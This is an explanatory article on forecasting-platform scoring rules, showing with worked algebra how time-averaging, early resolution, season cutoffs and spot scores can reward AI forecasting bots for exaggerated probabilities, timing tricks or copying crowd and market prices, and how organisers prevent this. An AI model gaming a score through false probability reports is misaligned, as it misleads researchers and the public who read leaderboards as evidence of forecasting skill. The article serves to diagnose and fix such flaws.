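# How AI Forecasters Can Exploit Forecasting Platform Scores, and How to Prevent It

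## What forecasting platforms reward, and what a proper score guarantees

A forecasting platform is a website that asks many people the same questions about the future, collects their answers as probabilities, and scores those answers once the outcomes are known. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are two of the best known. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, applies the idea to AI. It releases 500 questions every two weeks and compares the answers of language models with those of skilled humans. A Metaculus question from early 2026 asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. One on ForecastBench asked whether a certain swimmer would still hold a world record a month later. Both are binary questions, which resolve either Yes or No. Platforms also ask for dates, quantities and choices among several options, but binary questions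 are enough to show nearly everything that can go wrong with a score.

The forecasters on these sites used to be people. Many are now bots, which submit forecasts without a human approving each one. A bot is usually a language model with search tools and some code around it. Metaculus' main bot tournament in the summer of 2026 drew 274 bots, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Researchers and journalists read the rankings as evidence of how well AI can predict, start-ups advertise with them, and some contests pay cash. All of this assumes that forecasters climb the ranking by forecasting well and reporting what they believe.

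That assumption can fail in two ways, which people often confuse. First, a score can reward false reports, so that a forecaster who believes 80% does better by reporting 95%. Second, a score can reward honest reports and still fail to measure the forecaster's own skill. A bot that repeats the crowd's forecast may be honest, since that number may well be the best it has, but its good score shows very little about its ability to forecast. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several language models on ForecastBench copied market prices when their prompts contained them. A better formula can remove the reward for false reports, but copying usually calls for a different remedy, such as hiding the crowd's forecast for a while.

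### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Call the forecast probability of Yes *f*, and let the outcome *o* be 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The Brier score is the squared difference, (*f* − *o*)², so lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. (Brier's original formula adds up both outcomes, so some sites show numbers twice as large.)

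The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. A forecaster who gave 0% to what happened scores minus infinity. Metaculus prevents this on binary questions by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Both are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability they believe, and strictly proper if only that report is best. The expected value is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own belief. A naive score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the right answer is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die, where the chance of a six is about 17%. Reporting 17% gets an average score of 0.72, while reporting 5% gets a higher score of 0.80.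 Under the log score, reporting 17% gets the best average score, at −0.45, compared with −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%.

A second example shows the size of the effect. Metaculus rarely displays raw log scores, because people find it odd that they are always negative. It rescales them into the Baseline score, which is zero for a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability. On a binary question the formula is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened, so a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Suppose a forecaster believes that a question has an 80% chance of resolving Yes. The table below compares four probabilities they could report. The Baseline columns are Metaculus' own figures, and the last two columns apply the Brier and naive scores to the same case.

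| Report | Baseline if Yes | Baseline if No | Expected Baseline | Expected Brier (lower is better) | Expected naive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +48 | −74 | +24 | 0.170 | 0.62 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | **+28** | **0.160** | 0.68 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +21 | 0.170 | 0.74 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 | 0.196 | **0.79** |

The expected Baseline score for the honest report is 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × (−132), or about 28, and every other report does worse. The forecaster expects the 99% report to get the highest score four times out of five, but it has by far the worst average. Anyone who looks at only one question or a handful will therefore often see the exaggerator ahead.

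For the Brier score, the general proof takes one line. If the true belief is *p*, the expected score of a report *f* is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which rearranges to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term measures the question's uncertainty, which the forecaster can't change. The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. For the log score, the slope of the expected score is *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is also zero only at *f* = *p*. The two rules treat extreme forecasts differently. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 of a log point if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong, while the Brier score barely changes in either case.

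Because that first term is a square, small departures from an honest forecast barely lower the expected score. A forecaster who believes 80% gives up about 0.2 of an expected 28 Baseline points by reporting 82%, and about 1.3 by reporting 85%. A proper score therefore discourages large exaggerations strongly but small ones only weakly. If a contest adds even a modest reward for something else, such as finishing ahead of a rival, that reward can pull reports a few percentage points away from what forecasters believe.

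A bot's belief is best treated as the final output of the whole system, based on all the information it has, before anyone adjusts it for the sake of the contest. A language model may produce 97%, and the code around it may lower that to 93% because the developer has found the model to be overconfident. Metaculus' *FutureEval* overview notes that most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate them and cap the extremes. These steps are honest. Capping a forecast at 95% because the model sometimes misreads a question improves it, but raising 70% to 95% because only first place pays is a false report, even if no human ever looks at the number.

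### When the guarantee carries over to a contest

What the algebra proves is quite narrow. It covers one forecaster and one question, with a payoff equal to the score. Contests have many of each and pay in something else, usually rank or money. The guarantee carries over if five conditions hold:

1. The reward is linear in the score.
2. The organiser fixes the weight of every question, and of every moment within a question, in advance.
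3. Forecasters do not choose which questions to answer.
4. Each forecaster has one entry.
5. A forecast changes neither the outcome nor the rivals' forecasts.

An office football pool comes close to meeting the conditions under which a proper score rewards honest forecasts. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes one that the mathematics department at the University of York has run for many years, in which everyone submits probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each match of the World Cup or the Euros. Everyone forecasts the same matches, and the forecasts have little effect on the results. But the pool doesn't meet the condition that a forecaster's reward be linear in the score, because people will care about who wins the pool.

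Linearity is the condition that organisers break most easily, sometimes without noticing. Multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding a constant doesn't change which forecast has the best expected score, so the Baseline score is as proper as the log score it is based on. A nonlinear change can make it better to report something other than your true belief. In early 2026 ForecastBench adopted the Brier Index as its headline number, defined as 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, times 100%. It runs from 0% to 100%, with 50% for always answering 50%, and is easier to read than the Brier score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, first described the index as strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. Two readers pointed out the mistake, and a correction followed in March. On a single question, the square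 root cancels the square and leaves the naive score, so a forecaster who believes 80% can expect 68% by reporting 80% and 80% by reporting certainty.

Kučinskas and colleagues give two reasons why the damage in practice was small. First, the distortion shrinks as questions accumulate. With ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best report is already very close to 70%. Second, ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging over all questions, so the leaderboard order is the same as it would be under the plain Brier score. Whether forecasters should be rewarded by rank is a separate question, because rank is far from linear in the score. A forecaster who wins narrowly gets the same first place as one who wins by a large margin.

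The condition on weights means that the outcome must not affect how much a forecast counts. Metaculus suggests thinking of each second of a question's life as a separate question with its own score. The seconds can have different weights, as long as nobody adjusts them after seeing the outcome. This condition is harder to meet when questions resolve early. The same rule applies to weights across questions. Metaculus gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament, which is harmless if it sets those weights before the answers are known.

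When forecasters choose their own questions, their reports mostly stay honest, but their scores can't be compared fairly because they can get better scores by choosing more predictable questions. A forecaster who always knows the true probability has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 on questions with a 95% chance of Yes and 0.24 on questions with a 60% chance. The second score is about five times worse, even though the forecaster knows the true probability in both cases.

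Extra entries matter because someone with two accounts can take opposite sides of a bet and then point to whichever account did well. The last condition matters because a forecast that others can see may change what they forecast. When the reward depends on beating them, forecasters have reason to keep good information private or even to mislead. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) argued that Metaculus tournaments discouraged people from sharing information and encouraged them to distort their probabilities to reach the few paid places at the top. (Metaculus has changed its prize formula since then.) *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that contests over relative rank are zero-sum, so forecasters benefit more from a good technique if they keep it secret. Influence on the outcome itself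 is rarer but plausible, since Metaculus' bot tournaments include a category of questions about Metaculus.

### Writing down the whole reward

The first task for anyone who runs, enters or reads a leaderboard is to write out the five steps that lead from a single forecast to the final prize. Even if the scoring rule in the first step is flawless, the contest can go wrong at any of the later steps.

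The reward begins with the score at one moment, which on all the platforms here is a Brier or a log score.

A time-averaged score counts each forecast in proportion to how long it stood. Metaculus gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. The forecaster does nothing on day one, says 40% on day two and 70% on day three, leaves that standing through day four, and moves to 80% on day five. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the average is +27. The empty first day counts as zero, so forecasters who expect to score above zero benefit from starting early. Coverage is the share of the question's life during which a forecaster had a forecast standing, here four days out of five. (For a whole contest, coverage means the share of questions answered.) A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one stated moment. On Metaculus that moment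 is normally when the site reveals the Community Prediction, a median of all users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The time before that, when the site hides the Community Prediction, is called the hidden period.

The third step compares the forecaster with others. Metaculus' Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of the others on the same question. Say three people forecast 60%, 80% and 90%, and the answer is Yes. Their Peer scores are about −35, +8 and +26, which sum to zero apart from rounding, as Peer scores always do. Good Judgment Open has used a relative Brier score, which is the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's. Subtracting other people's results does not weaken the incentive to forecast honestly as long as the forecaster cannot affect those results, because the amount subtracted is then the same whatever the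 forecaster reports. ForecastBench instead adjusts each Brier score for the question's difficulty, so that systems that answered different questions can be compared in one table.

Next the organiser combines the questions, by a sum or an average. Finally the total becomes a rank, a medal or a payment.

The table sets out these steps for six contests. An asterisk marks a step at which one of the five conditions fails.

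| Contest | One moment | Over time | Against others | Over questions | Into rank or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus site leaderboard, Baseline | Log score, rescaled | Average over the scheduled length | A fixed "chance" forecast | Sum over the questions a forecaster picks * | Rank and medals * |
| Metaculus site leaderboard, Peer | Log score | Average over the scheduled length | Everyone else on the question * | Average weighted by coverage, with a special rule below 40 questions * | Rank and medals * |
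| Metaculus human tournaments | Log score | Average over the scheduled length | Everyone else on the question * | Weighted sum; a skipped question counts as 0 * | Prize share proportional to the square of the sum * |
| Metaculus FutureEval bot tournaments | Log score | None (spot score) | Every other bot on the question * | Sum; a skipped question counts as 0 * | Rank, and a share of $50,000 * |
| Good Judgment Open (as of 2021) | Brier score | Average over the days the question was open * | Minus the crowd's Brier score * | The questions a forecaster picks * | Rank * |
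| ForecastBench | Brier score | None (one forecast per round) | Adjustment for difficulty | Mean of the averages on two question types; gaps count as 50% | Rank * |

Metaculus awards tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, so a forecaster with twice another's total gets four times the money. A forecaster with a negative total gets nothing, and since June 2025 Metaculus has paid no prize below $50. Metaculus argues that this rule is "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, and that squaring the total encourages people to forecast early and on every question. Whether the rule is close enough to proper depends on the number of questions and how tight the competition is.

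In the time column, Metaculus keeps its weights fixed by dividing by the question's scheduled length when it averages scores over time, even if the question resolves early. Sempere and Lawsen found in 2021 that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper. The table describes the rule from that period, so prospective entrants should check the site's current rules.

The asterisks under "against others" reflect two conditions. On the main Metaculus site and on Good Judgment Open, forecasts feed into a crowd forecast that rivals can see. In the bot tournaments, one operator can have multiple entries. In spring 2026, by its own published counts, Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots, for the legitimate purpose of comparing language models under a common prompt. But a Peer score measures distance from the field, and these bots made up more than a third of it.

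When a platform combines scores across questions, the choice between a sum and an average determines how it treats forecasters who skip some. Metaculus ranks its bots by the sum because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions, and because a sum encourages entrants to answer more questions. The site leaderboards each combine accuracy and activity in their own way.

ForecastBench comes closest to meeting the table's conditions for honest reporting, mostly because of its timetable. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the question set appears at midnight UTC, and teams have until 23:59:59 that day to upload their answers. The set contains 250 questions from prediction platforms and 250 that software generates from data series such as share prices and inflation rates. A system joins the main leaderboard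 after 50 days. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adds that a system must answer 95% of the questions, that ForecastBench fills any gap with a forecast of 50%, and that the overall score is a plain mean of the scores on the two halves. Teams therefore have almost no room to choose their questions and none to time an update. Yet models still copied the market on this benchmark. A contest can meet nearly every condition for honest reporting and still give credit for somebody else's forecast, so the table should never be the only check.

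### What changes when the forecaster is a bot

Most of these rules predate capable bots. Their designers could count on people not to bother exploiting several weaknesses, which would have taken a lot of work for very little money.

Answering every question is the clearest case. Very few people answer most of the questions in the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular contest for humans. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus' own research, reports that 51 of 551 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions in summer 2025, 42 of 539 that autumn, and 54 of 1,130 in spring 2026. A bot needs only computing time to answer another question, and in FutureEval even that may be free, because Metaculus passes on credits donated by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

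The same synthesis shows that a forecaster's rank depends partly on how many questions it answers. In summer 2025, one of Metaculus' simple in-house bots came 37th out of 551 in the Cup. It also came 37th among the 51 forecasters who had answered most of the questions, well below the middle of that group, so all 36 forecasters ahead of it in the full ranking belonged to the group too. In the two following seasons, Metaculus' entry came 23rd on both lists and then 33rd on both. The bot wasn't cheating, and its reports may have been honest. The fault here is that the score measures something besides skill.

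Bots can also update their forecasts on every question within an hour of news, which a person can keep up for only a few. Under a time-averaged score, a forecaster who updates that quickly beats one with equally good judgment who updates once a week. Some would call this a real advantage of machines and see no reason to correct for it. That seems fair if the contest is meant to find the most useful source of current probabilities, but it is a problem if the aim is to compare judgment. FutureEval's spot scores remove most of this advantage, since its main tournaments do not require updating.

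A developer can also launch five variants of a bot in an afternoon, whereas a person with five accounts has to think up five sets of forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, which share the name of a forecasting company, finished second and fifth. In July 2026, one company, Torchcast, held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. Entering several versions is a normal way to find out which works best, but it also gives a company more chances to get a high score by luck, so a reader who sees only its best result will overrate the company.

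Tuning against the score probably matters most in the long run. Metaculus runs a small automated contest called MiniBench, with about 60 questions every two weeks, to give developers quick feedback on their bots. That is more than 1,500 scored questions a year. A developer can try variants and keep whichever scores best without learning why. If a quirk of the scoring favours forecasts that lean slightly towards Yes, a human forecaster would have to notice it and decide to exploit it, but tuning can make a bot lean towards Yes without anyone intending it. The developer may sincerely believe that the bot has become better at forecasting.

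### How good the bots are now

Bots are now good enough that such details can affect who comes first. Each season, Metaculus tests them against a team of ten Pro Forecasters, people chosen for their track record, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It compares the two teams using a head-to-head score, which works like a Peer score with a single opponent. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

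In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03. On a binary question, that gap means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. In spring 2026, over 99 shared questions, the bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros were ahead on 64% of those questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. In Wilson's results for the following summer, the bots scored −0.26 (two-sided p = 0.935), a statistical tie.

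Those scores are for the combined forecasts of the ten best bots. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. The typical bot is much weaker than the best ones. When Wilson combined all 274 summer bots into one team, the team scored −12.08.

On 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer Metaculus Cup with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). An AI went on to win the Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Metaculus's own bot had come 37th a year earlier, but it was a plain language model with a news search, whereas the recent leaders include specialised systems from forecasting companies.

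ForecastBench provides similar evidence. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the superforecaster data dated from 2024, and the Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes from the Cup and ForecastBench that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

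That summary seems right, but the contests measure different things. The Pro comparison uses spot scores and hides the human forecasts from the bots. The Cup follows Metaculus' ordinary tournament rules, under which constant updating raises scores and the Community Prediction becomes visible once any hidden period is over. Nobody can tell from the final totals how much of a winning bot's lead came from better judgment and how much from faster updating. Bots cannot win money in the Cup, so their makers get nothing from the squared prize formula, but they do get a rank and the publicity that comes with it.

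The summer gap between the Pros and the best bots was 0.26 points per question. On the same scale, a forecaster who believes 80% but reports 83% loses about 0.31 points on average. A scoring quirk worth a third of a point did not affect anyone's conclusions when the gap was 20 points, but it is now large enough to change which side comes out ahead.

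## Checking how the score treats time

Any platform that lets forecasters update their forecasts has to decide how much weight to give each part of the time a question is open. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus have both averaged scores over time, using similar-looking formulas that have different divisors. With the wrong divisor, a forecaster can expect a better score from reporting 74% for an event they think is only 10% likely. Even with the right divisor, averaging over time rewards updating quickly and staying active as well as good judgment, which gives bots an advantage.

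### Questions that can resolve early

A question on whether a minister will resign this year can resolve Yes on any day, but it can resolve No only when the year is over. Suppose the platform averages the Brier score from opening to resolution. The first two weeks make up the whole average if the minister resigns at the end of them, but only 2 weeks out of 52 if the minister stays. The opening forecast therefore counts 26 times as much in the first case, so a forecaster can improve its expected score by opening with a probability higher than it believes.

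Sempere and Lawsen proved that this makes the score improper. In a slightly generalised version of their setup, the event can happen at only one moment, after a fraction *f* of the scheduled time, and the forecaster believes it will happen with probability *t*. If that moment passes without the event, the answer is plainly No, and the forecaster moves to 0% and scores perfectly from then on. Call the opening report *x*. An early Yes gives a score of (1 − *x*)², because the average stops there. A No gives *f* × *x*², because the opening report makes up only a fraction *f* of the average. The expected score is

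*t*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *t*) × *f* × *x*²

and it is lowest, which for a Brier score means best, at

*x* = *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*) × *f*).

The best report is the honest one if *f* is 1, meaning the event can't come early, and is too high for any smaller *f*. The best odds to report are the honest odds divided by *f*. In Sempere and Lawsen's main example, the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of happening two weeks into a one-year question. Dividing those odds of 1 to 9 by 2/52 gives 26 to 9, or 74%. Reporting 74% instead of 10% improves the expected Brier score from 0.081 to 0.026.

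Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the best report under it follows the same formula. The time rule gives Yes a weight of *t* and No a weight of (1 − *t*) × *f*, so any strictly proper score rewards the report that matches those distorted weights. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't help either, because the forecaster can't change that score. The table below shows how quickly the problem grows.

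| Honest belief | Best report if the event can come only halfway through | Only after 10% of the scheduled time | Only after 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 98% |
| 60% | 75% | 94% | 99% |

Sempere and Lawsen also give a more extreme example, in which the forecaster believes 1% and the event can happen only on the first day of a two-year question. They give the answer as 99.86%, but they put 1 into the formula where *t* = 0.01 belongs. The correct answer is about 88%, which is still far above 1% but doesn't support their remark that such forecasters should enter 100%. For a 1% belief to justify even 99.5%, the question would have to run for about 54 years.

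Real events seldom have a single possible date. Suppose instead that the event has the same small chance of happening on each day of the year, adding up to 10%. Repeating the calculation day by day gives a best report of 43% on the opening day, 22% after a month and 7% at the halfway point. The honest figures are 10%, 9% and 5%. So the exaggeration should be worst at the start and then fade. (If a question asks whether the minister will *stay* all year, everything flips and the reports lean towards No. The pull is always towards whichever answer can arrive first.)

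Sempere and Lawsen found a curve of roughly this kind on Good Judgment Open, on a question about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being Thailand's prime minister before 23 April 2021. They thought the consensus was far too high at the beginning, and its path was broadly the one the flawed score rewards. One of their comparisons was with Laplace's rule, which uses the time already served to estimate the chance of a departure. Prayut had been in office for 2,346 days when the question opened, so the rule gives about a 7% chance that he would leave in the following 182 days.

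This is only one question, and a crowd that overreacted to the news could have produced much the same curve. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone did it on purpose. Forecasters may treat their scores as feedback and gradually adopt whatever scored well, or those who happen to start with high probabilities may rise to the top of the rankings. Both explanations apply even better to bots than to people, because developers tune bots against past scores.

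Good Judgment, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It said it had raised the matter years earlier, during a forecasting programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, but the other participants voted not to correct it. It also said that its superforecasters' in-house platform used a proper scoring rule. The public site still used the flawed score in 2021.

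It is harder to establish whether it does now. Good Judgment Open ran on software from Cultivate Labs, and *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the scoring formula. For each day, the formula subtracts the median forecaster's Brier score from the forecaster's own. It then adds up the differences and divides by the number of days the question was open. An early resolution makes that number smaller. The site may have changed its rule since 2020.

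An entrant can check which rule a site uses by looking at their score on one old question that resolved well before its scheduled end, provided they had a forecast standing from the first day. If the score equals their full average difference from the crowd, the site divides by the time up to resolution. If the score is smaller in proportion to the scheduled time left, the site has fixed the flaw. Old track records call for the same caution because they may have been scored under the flawed rule. CSET-Foretell, a Georgetown University forecasting site, also used that rule in 2021. It later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since shut down, though its rankings remain online as an archive.

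### Averaging over the scheduled length

The fix is to divide by the question's scheduled length, even if it resolves early, and to count the time after resolution as zero for everyone. In the minister example, an early Yes now gives *f* × (1 − *x*)², while a No still gives *f* × *x*². Because *f* multiplies both scores, it no longer affects which *x* is best, and the best report is the honest *t*. With the same numbers, the expected score is now 0.0035 for reporting 10% and 0.0194 for reporting 74%, which is more than five times worse.

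This also works when the event can come at any time, because each moment becomes a separate question with a fixed weight. The forecast standing at noon on a given Tuesday affects only the score for that moment, which counts the same whether the minister resigns on Wednesday or never. The forecaster therefore can't do better than report what they believe at that moment. Under the flawed rule, a resignation on Wednesday would make Tuesday count for more.

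Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) lists a fix for early resolutions among the benefits of the site's time-based score, and Sempere and Lawsen later cited Metaculus as a site that handles them correctly. Under this score, however, questions that resolve early count for very little. A forecaster who says 90% on a year-long question that resolves Yes after two weeks has a Baseline score of +85 for those two weeks but gets only +3 for the question. This surprised new users enough that Metaculus added an FAQ entry on why a correct forecast can earn a small score.

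"Truncation" can refer to either the flaw or its repair. Metaculus calls its repair "score truncation", meaning that scores drop to zero after the resolution date. Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the flaw, meaning that the platform cuts off the period it divides by, and they advise against it. An organiser who reads that a platform "truncates" therefore needs to ask what it divides by.

The same check applies to newer scores for AI. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that replays world events, sums an agent's daily scores on a question and divides by the number of days the question was open. This score is improper if the question closes when the event happens, but a last day fixed in advance avoids the problem.

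A score that gives later days more weight can make the problem worse. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Brier score whose weights rise steadily from the first day to the last, because forecasting gets easier as information arrives and late errors are less excusable. The paper describes this score as strictly proper, which requires that the total weight not depend on the outcome. If an organiser added up the weights only until an early resolution, the first two weeks would make up the whole score after a Yes but about 0.15% of it after a No. The best report for the 10% forecaster would then rise from 74% to 99%.

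Even with the divisor fixed, forecasters may lean towards the early answer because they care more about points they will get soon. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% of CSET-Foretell on whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. The forecaster wrote that a Yes would bring a lot of points, while a No would arrive so late that they probably wouldn't care any more. The algebra is the same as before, with impatience in place of *f*. Someone who values those distant points half as much does best by doubling the honest odds, which means reporting 18% instead of 10%.

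There is some evidence that this happens. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines Metaculus data and finds substantially inflated forecasts on questions where the event can occur early. Because Metaculus averages over the scheduled length, the divisor can't be the cause, and the paper attributes the inflation to a preference for early rewards. It also concludes that there is little practical room to correct this through incentives. The developer of a language model may have the same preference, even though the model itself does not. A company that plans to replace its bot in six months, or needs a good ranking before its next funding round, gets no benefit from a question that resolves No in three years.

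### Questions still open when the season ends

An organiser can use the right divisor for every question and still reintroduce the flaw when adding up the scores. Suppose a contest opens 100 year-long questions on 1 January, each asking "Will this happen by December?", and ends scoring on 31 March. Each event has a 15% chance of happening during the year and a 4% chance of happening by the end of March. By then, about four questions have resolved Yes. The other 96 are still open, and the organiser leaves them out of the total.

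Every question that counts has resolved Yes. An honest bot that said 15% gets a Baseline score of −174 on each one, while a bot that said 99% to everything gets +99. (Averaging over the scheduled length shrinks both scores by the same factor, so the second bot still scores higher.) The early-resolution formula also applies here. If the contest counts every Yes but only a fraction of the Nos, a bot does best by dividing its honest odds by that fraction and reporting the result. Here the fraction is zero, so the bot does best by reporting the highest probability the site accepts.

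To avoid this, the organiser should choose questions by their scheduled end, not by whether they have resolved. A question due in December belongs in a season that closes after December, even if it resolves Yes in February. The organiser can safely allow extra time for slow data. Metaculus waits 100 days after each leaderboard period ends, because some results, such as US GDP figures, come out months after the period they describe. Allowing extra time causes a problem only if one answer takes longer to confirm than the other, and the organiser can fix that by waiting longer.

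This problem probably affects bots most often in their developers' own tests. A developer who launches a bot in May and checks it in July against "everything that has resolved so far" has the same lopsided sample as the contest that closes in March. The test will make the bot look too cautious about things happening soon, and when the developer corrects this nonexistent fault, the bot will start reporting probabilities that are too high. MiniBench avoids most of this because its rounds last only two weeks, but developers who test on longer questions should use only those whose scheduled end has passed.

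### When to enter, and whether one can leave

Time-averaged scores usually give a forecaster zero for any time without a forecast. This would fail with a plain Brier score, where zero is perfect and the best strategy would be never to forecast. It works only when zero represents a modest performance, as it does under the Baseline and relative scores. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, wrote in an online comment that not forecasting on its platforms "is effectively the median score".

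A forecaster who wants points should therefore enter as soon as their expected score turns positive. Under the Baseline score, that means entering immediately, because an honest forecaster never expects a negative score. A forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely expects 28 points if they enter on the first day, but only 14 if they enter halfway through the question.

Under the Peer score, the answer depends on what the rivals know. Suppose they have read a report that points to the right answer 80% of the time, and they put 80% on whichever answer it supports. A bot that hasn't found the report says 50%. If this lasted for the whole question, the bot would lose about 19 points on average, so it would do better not to forecast until it knows as much as its rivals. Whenever it does have a forecast standing, its best forecast is still its true belief. But two equally skilled bots can get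 very different scores because one chose a better time to forecast.

Other ways of filling the gap also have problems. Some studies average the Brier score only over the days after a forecaster's first forecast, which, as Schuler and colleagues point out, rewards anyone who waits until the question has become easy. Other studies give late arrivals the crowd's average score for the days they missed. This also rewards waiting, because the crowd improves in the meantime and the absent forecaster gets the benefit. Schuler and colleagues instead treat an absent forecaster as having forecast 50%.

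The choice of score can change what researchers conclude about forecasting. Schuler and colleagues recalculated the results of a four-year geopolitical tournament with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. Under the ordinary Brier score, a short course in probability and working in a team both seemed to improve people's forecasts. Under the score that counts timing, neither helped, and only putting the top 2% of forecasters together in teams did. One explanation they suggest is that training and meetings take time, so those forecasters submitted their forecasts later. If so, each score measures something real, and readers need to know which one a study used.

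For leaderboards that rank by an average, Metaculus considered a different fix: weighting each question by how long the forecaster took part. Suppose a forecaster averages +20 over 40 fully covered questions, then enters another halfway through and does equally well from there. The time-averaged score on that question is +10, which would slightly lower a plain average. The weighted average stays at +20, so arriving late doesn't lower it. The site's Peer leaderboard now works this way. However, this method also lets a forecaster wait for the moments when the rest of the field looks weakest.

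It also matters whether forecasters can leave a question. Sempere and Lawsen assume in their account of the Cultivate Labs score that nobody can withdraw, so a forecaster who stops updating falls further and further behind. The RAND Forecasting Initiative used the same company's software, and according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), forecasters couldn't delete a forecast but could quit a question, which stopped the scoring from the next day. On Metaculus, according to its FAQ, a forecast stands until the forecaster updates it. Entrants should look for a withdrawal option or an expiry date before they start, because an abandoned forecast can keep losing points for months.

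Letting forecasters quit mostly protects people who have other things to do. But if the platform averages scores only over the days a forecaster took part, a bot could exploit this by forecasting on the easy days and skipping the hard ones. Automatic expiry also helps by removing abandoned forecasts from the comparison, which eliminates some of the points available for beating people who have stopped paying attention.

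### Points for being faster than the field

Those points can add up quickly. Suppose a question is open for ten days and every forecaster is at 60%. On the first morning, news comes out that makes Yes almost certain. A bot moves to 99% at once. The other forecasters are busy and take two days to do the same. The question resolves Yes on schedule.

For the first two days, the bot's log score beats everyone else's by ln(0.99/0.60), or 0.50, which is 50 Peer points. For the other eight days the difference is zero, so the bot averages 10 points over the ten days. For comparison, the median Peer score on binary and multiple-choice questions was about +2 when Metaculus published its figures in 2023. The bot earns its 10 points by updating sooner, not by having better judgment, since all the forecasters read the same news and drew the same conclusion.

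In general, the bot's gain is 100 × ln(new probability / old probability) × (rivals' delay / length of the question), where the probabilities are those given to the answer that turned out right. If the rivals catch up within two hours, the gain shrinks to 0.4 points. If half of them are as fast as the bot, the gain halves. So speed is rewarded most on short questions where there is big news and rivals are slow to update. If one question in every forty were like the ten-day example, a bot's average would rise by 0.25 points. That is about the size of the summer gap between the Pros and the best bots, although that gap was measured with spot scores, so faster updating didn't contribute to it.

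A bot can outscore other forecasters without any news, just by accounting for the time that has passed. Suppose an event has a constant daily risk that adds up to 50% over the life of a question. As the deadline approaches and nothing happens, the right forecast falls towards zero. If every other forecaster enters 50% at the start and never updates, a bot that lowers its forecast every day to match will earn about 9 Peer points per question on average.

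Metaculus says it rewards updates because people use the site for current probabilities, and time-averaged scores encourage forecasters to keep theirs current. But it concedes that forecasters may score badly because they had no time to update, even if their judgment is good.

### Scoring a single moment instead

A spot score removes most of the gain from constant updating. Metaculus suggested two versions for a future leaderboard. One would use the last forecast made before the hidden period ends, typically two or three days after the question opens. The other would use the forecast in place after 10% of the question's lifetime. Metaculus noted that the first version would reward judgment without requiring forecasters to follow the news constantly, and would give no credit for seeking out questions that others had neglected.

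But a spot score rewards waiting until just before the snapshot. If the news in the ten-day example breaks after one bot has submitted and before the snapshot, a rival that submits at the last minute beats it by the full 50 points, not by the 10 it would gain if scores were averaged over the whole question. A developer can get this advantage by scheduling the bot to run an hour before the deadline. People can do this too, but a person is less likely to be available before each of 60 different deadlines. Waiting for the crowd's forecast to appear is a separate problem.

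The simplest defence is a short window, such as ForecastBench's single day, which leaves little fresh news to wait for. Keeping the scoring time secret helps less. If the organiser picks that time at random from the question's scheduled life, the expected score equals the time-averaged score, so scoring again rewards speed, and luck affects the result more.

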